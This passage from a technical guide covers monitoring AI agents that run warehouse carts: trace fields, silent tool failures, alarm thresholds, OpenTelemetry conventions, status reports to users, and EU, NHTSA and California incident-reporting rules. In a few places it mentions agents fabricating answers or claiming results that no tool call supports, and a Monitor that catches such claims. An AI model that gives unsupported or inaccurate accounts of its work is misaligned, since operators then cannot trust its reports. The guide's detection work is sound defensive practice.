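| Call | Positions of all carts, requested at 10:00:05, with the task and call numbers |
| Raw result | Cart 7 in aisle 4 at 12.0 metres, and the values for the other eleven carts |
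| Age of data | Five seconds, against a limit of three |
| Result passed to the model | The full error message |
| Fallback used | Two retries, stop orders to all moving carts, then a camera image of aisle 4 |
| What the agent then claimed | "Cart 7's position is unknown" |

The raw result and the message to the model need separate fields because the harness replaced the result with the message. If the engineer had only the message, they could not check whether the harness had rejected good data, and if they had only the raw result, it would look as if the model had ignored a valid position. Raw results may contain customer data, so the operator should restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

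A review of these records should start with whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure, because language models judge these outcomes more consistently than they sort failures into categories such as "retry loop" or "fabrication". When Kaynar and colleagues had two models classify 216 runs, the models agreed on the outcome in 94% of runs but on the failure category in only 67%. Outcomes are also easier to count from month to month.

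### Why error rates miss silent failures

Many operators watch a dashboard that shows the share of calls that return an error. Suppose the warehouse's tools handle 10,000 calls a day and 100 fail. If the failures follow the mix in the public MCP bug reports, about 19 return wrong content without an error. The dashboard then shows an error rate of at most 0.81%, although 1% of calls failed, even if time limits turn every missing reply into an error.

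Without the age check, the dashboard would show no failures during the position fault. If the model requested positions every five seconds from 10:00 until the restart at 10:20, the dashboard would count 240 successful calls.

The reported error rate can fall even when a tool gets worse. Suppose a stock database fails on 2% of queries, and a programmer adds code that replaces each exception with an empty list. The reported error rate drops from 2% to zero, but the agent now tells customers that items are out of stock whenever a query fails. Operators should investigate a sudden fall in reported errors after a software change.

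### Alarms for failures without an error message

Alarms for silent failures have to check the results themselves. Three such alarms, plus one for missing heartbeats, cover many of the failures that don't show up in the error rate.

The harness already compares each value's age with a limit, so it can notify the operators whenever it rejects a value as too old. It should raise one alarm for each data source. If the position service stops, a separate alarm for each of twelve carts would make a single fault look like many.

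An unusual number of empty results can indicate a fault. If 4% of stock queries normally return an empty list and the agent makes 200 queries an hour, it gets an average of eight empty lists an hour. If queries are independent, 20 or more occur by chance in about one hour in 5,700, so an alarm set at 20 would go off falsely once or twice a year. A fault that empties a tenth of all replies raises the hourly average to about 27 and would probably set off the alarm within an hour. A fault that empties 2% adds only about four an hour and would usually go unnoticed. The operator can detect smaller faults by counting over a whole day, but will find out about them later.

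Ordinary code can find claims that have no supporting result by comparing the values in each answer with the results in the record, as the Monitor does before an agent submits its answer. Code can check reported actions the same way. If the agent reports that it sent cart 3 to collect a load, the record should contain an order number from the order tool. Like the Monitor's checks, this comparison misses totals calculated from half a table.

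Complaints from the agent itself make a poor alarm. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated 58.8% of plausible wrong values as a problem, but also 26.8% of correct results. If one result in a hundred were wrong, only about one complaint in 46 would concern a wrong result:

(0.01 × 58.8%) / (0.01 × 58.8% + 0.99 × 26.8%) ≈ 2.2%

The complaints are still worth keeping in the record, where they can help an engineer find the moment at which something changed.

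### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Operators who use several agent frameworks need their records in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines such formats for software in general. Its traces each record the path of one request through a system and are made up of spans, which record single operations such as a tool call. The project's conventions for generative AI specify names for these spans and for the details attached to them.

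The conventions have grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls in 1.38, conventions for MCP in 1.39 and a rule in 1.41 that a tool-call span's name must include the tool's name. None of these changes covers the age of the data, the fallback used or what the agent later claimed, so a builder has to add these as custom fields.

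The format is not yet stable. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), and had not officially released them there as of 21 August. The project still labels them "Development".

Renaming a field can disable an alarm without anyone noticing. For example, version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After an upgrade, an alarm that searches for the old name finds nothing, and operators may assume that nothing has failed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* reduces this risk by advising existing tools to keep their current version as the default and offer newer ones as an option. Operators can also stay on one version and set an alarm for when the number of matching spans drops to zero.

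### What to tell the user

The shift manager who asked for two pallets at the loading dock doesn't need the call number or the age limit. The manager needs to know what the agent could not find out and which of its earlier statements no longer hold. A report sent at 10:01 might read:

> The two pallets for customer B have not reached the dock, and their arrival time is unknown. The position service has supplied no new data since 10:00:00, so the earlier estimate of 10:03 is no longer reliable. The plan to send cart 9 over the aisle 4 crossing is on hold because it depended on cart 7's position. A camera image from 10:00:15 shows cart 7 standing in aisle 4 with both pallets. The stock figures and the list of orders do not depend on the position service and are still valid. All moving carts have orders to stop, but camera images have confirmed this only for cart 7. An engineer needs to restart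 the position program. The next update will follow at 10:10, or earlier if position data returns.

The message begins with what the agent doesn't know because a reader in a hurry may stop after two sentences. "Cart 7 is delayed" would also be true, but it would let the manager assume that the agent knows where the cart is and when it will arrive.

The harness can store each conclusion with the tool calls it relied on, so that the affected conclusions can be listed after a failure. For example, it would record that the arrival estimate used the position service, and that the number of pallets came from the order tool and a camera image. If the position service fails, a search of these records finds every conclusion that has used it since the failure began. Without the records, the model has to infer from the conversation what each statement was based on, which becomes less reliable once the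 harness has compacted the conversation.

The report itself must state the result and any gaps in it. Kaynar and colleagues did not count an answer as correct if it only said that the agent had written its results to a file. A user who receives such an answer may never open the file and would then miss the warning in it.

### When the failed link carries the report

If the radio link to the operator goes down, the harness needs another way to report the failure, such as a text message over the mobile network, a display in the control room or a warning light on the carts. The two routes should have as few systems in common as possible. For example, an email alert will not arrive if the mail server uses the login service that has just failed.

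The operator's equipment should also raise an alarm when the agent's heartbeats stop, in case the agent has crashed or lost every route out.

The harness should keep its own copy of each report and trace, then send them when the link returns. Each should include both the time of the event and the time of sending. If the message "cart 7 has stopped in aisle 4" arrives twenty minutes late without a time, the operator may send somebody into an aisle where carts are moving again.

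### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The requirement applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers do not have to report a tool failure that caused none of these harms, even if it nearly did.

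The dates became harder to interpret in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act. It kept Article 73's starting date but delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the EU laws in Annex I. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty has legal force but almost nothing to apply to until then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, supports this reading. It gives December 2027 as the start of the obligations for Annex III systems, and adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The provisions that start in December 2026 do not affect this reading, because they deal with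 intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material and synthetic content.

The Omnibus generally requires a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model to report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) includes a draft reporting form to help providers prepare.

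The warehouse's carts would probably fall under different reporting rules, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. Article 73 does not apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Crash reports for driverless vehicles

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The current version of its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road, the system was engaged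 within the 30 seconds before it, and it had one of several consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag.

The order therefore covers some crashes in which nobody was hurt, but it does not cover failures without a crash. A robotaxi that stalls at a dark junction and blocks an ambulance does not have to be reported under the order unless something hits it. Most of the stalls in San Francisco involved no crash. In 2026, NHTSA proposed extending and modifying the reporting and took comments until 25 June.

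According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency also warned developers in a letter of 8 July about cars that drove into emergency scenes or got in the way of ambulances and firefighters. Members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and coordination with first responders, but neither the letter nor the bill obliges anyone to report a stall.

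California has gone further for test vehicles. In 2025, its regulations required companies to report within ten days any collision during testing that caused injury or property damage. Companies also had to file an annual report listing every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode switched off because of a fault or a test driver took over for safety. This included failures that harmed nobody, such as the loss of a sensor that the driver dealt with in time. The disengagement requirement did not apply to cars in commercial service. The state has been revising its rules, so an operator should check the current text.

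| Rule | What triggers a report | Does it cover a failure that harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A malfunction of a high-risk system that leads to a listed harm | No |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A crash with one of the specified consequences | Only if there was a crash, for example one that inflated an air bag |
| California's testing rules, as of 2025 | A collision with injury or damage, or a disengagement | Yes, for disengagements of test vehicles |

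None of these rules would require a report if cart 7 and cart 9 missed each other by half a metre in a private warehouse. The operator would have to decide in advance to record such near misses and report them to whoever maintains the position service, because the same cache may also serve other warehouses.
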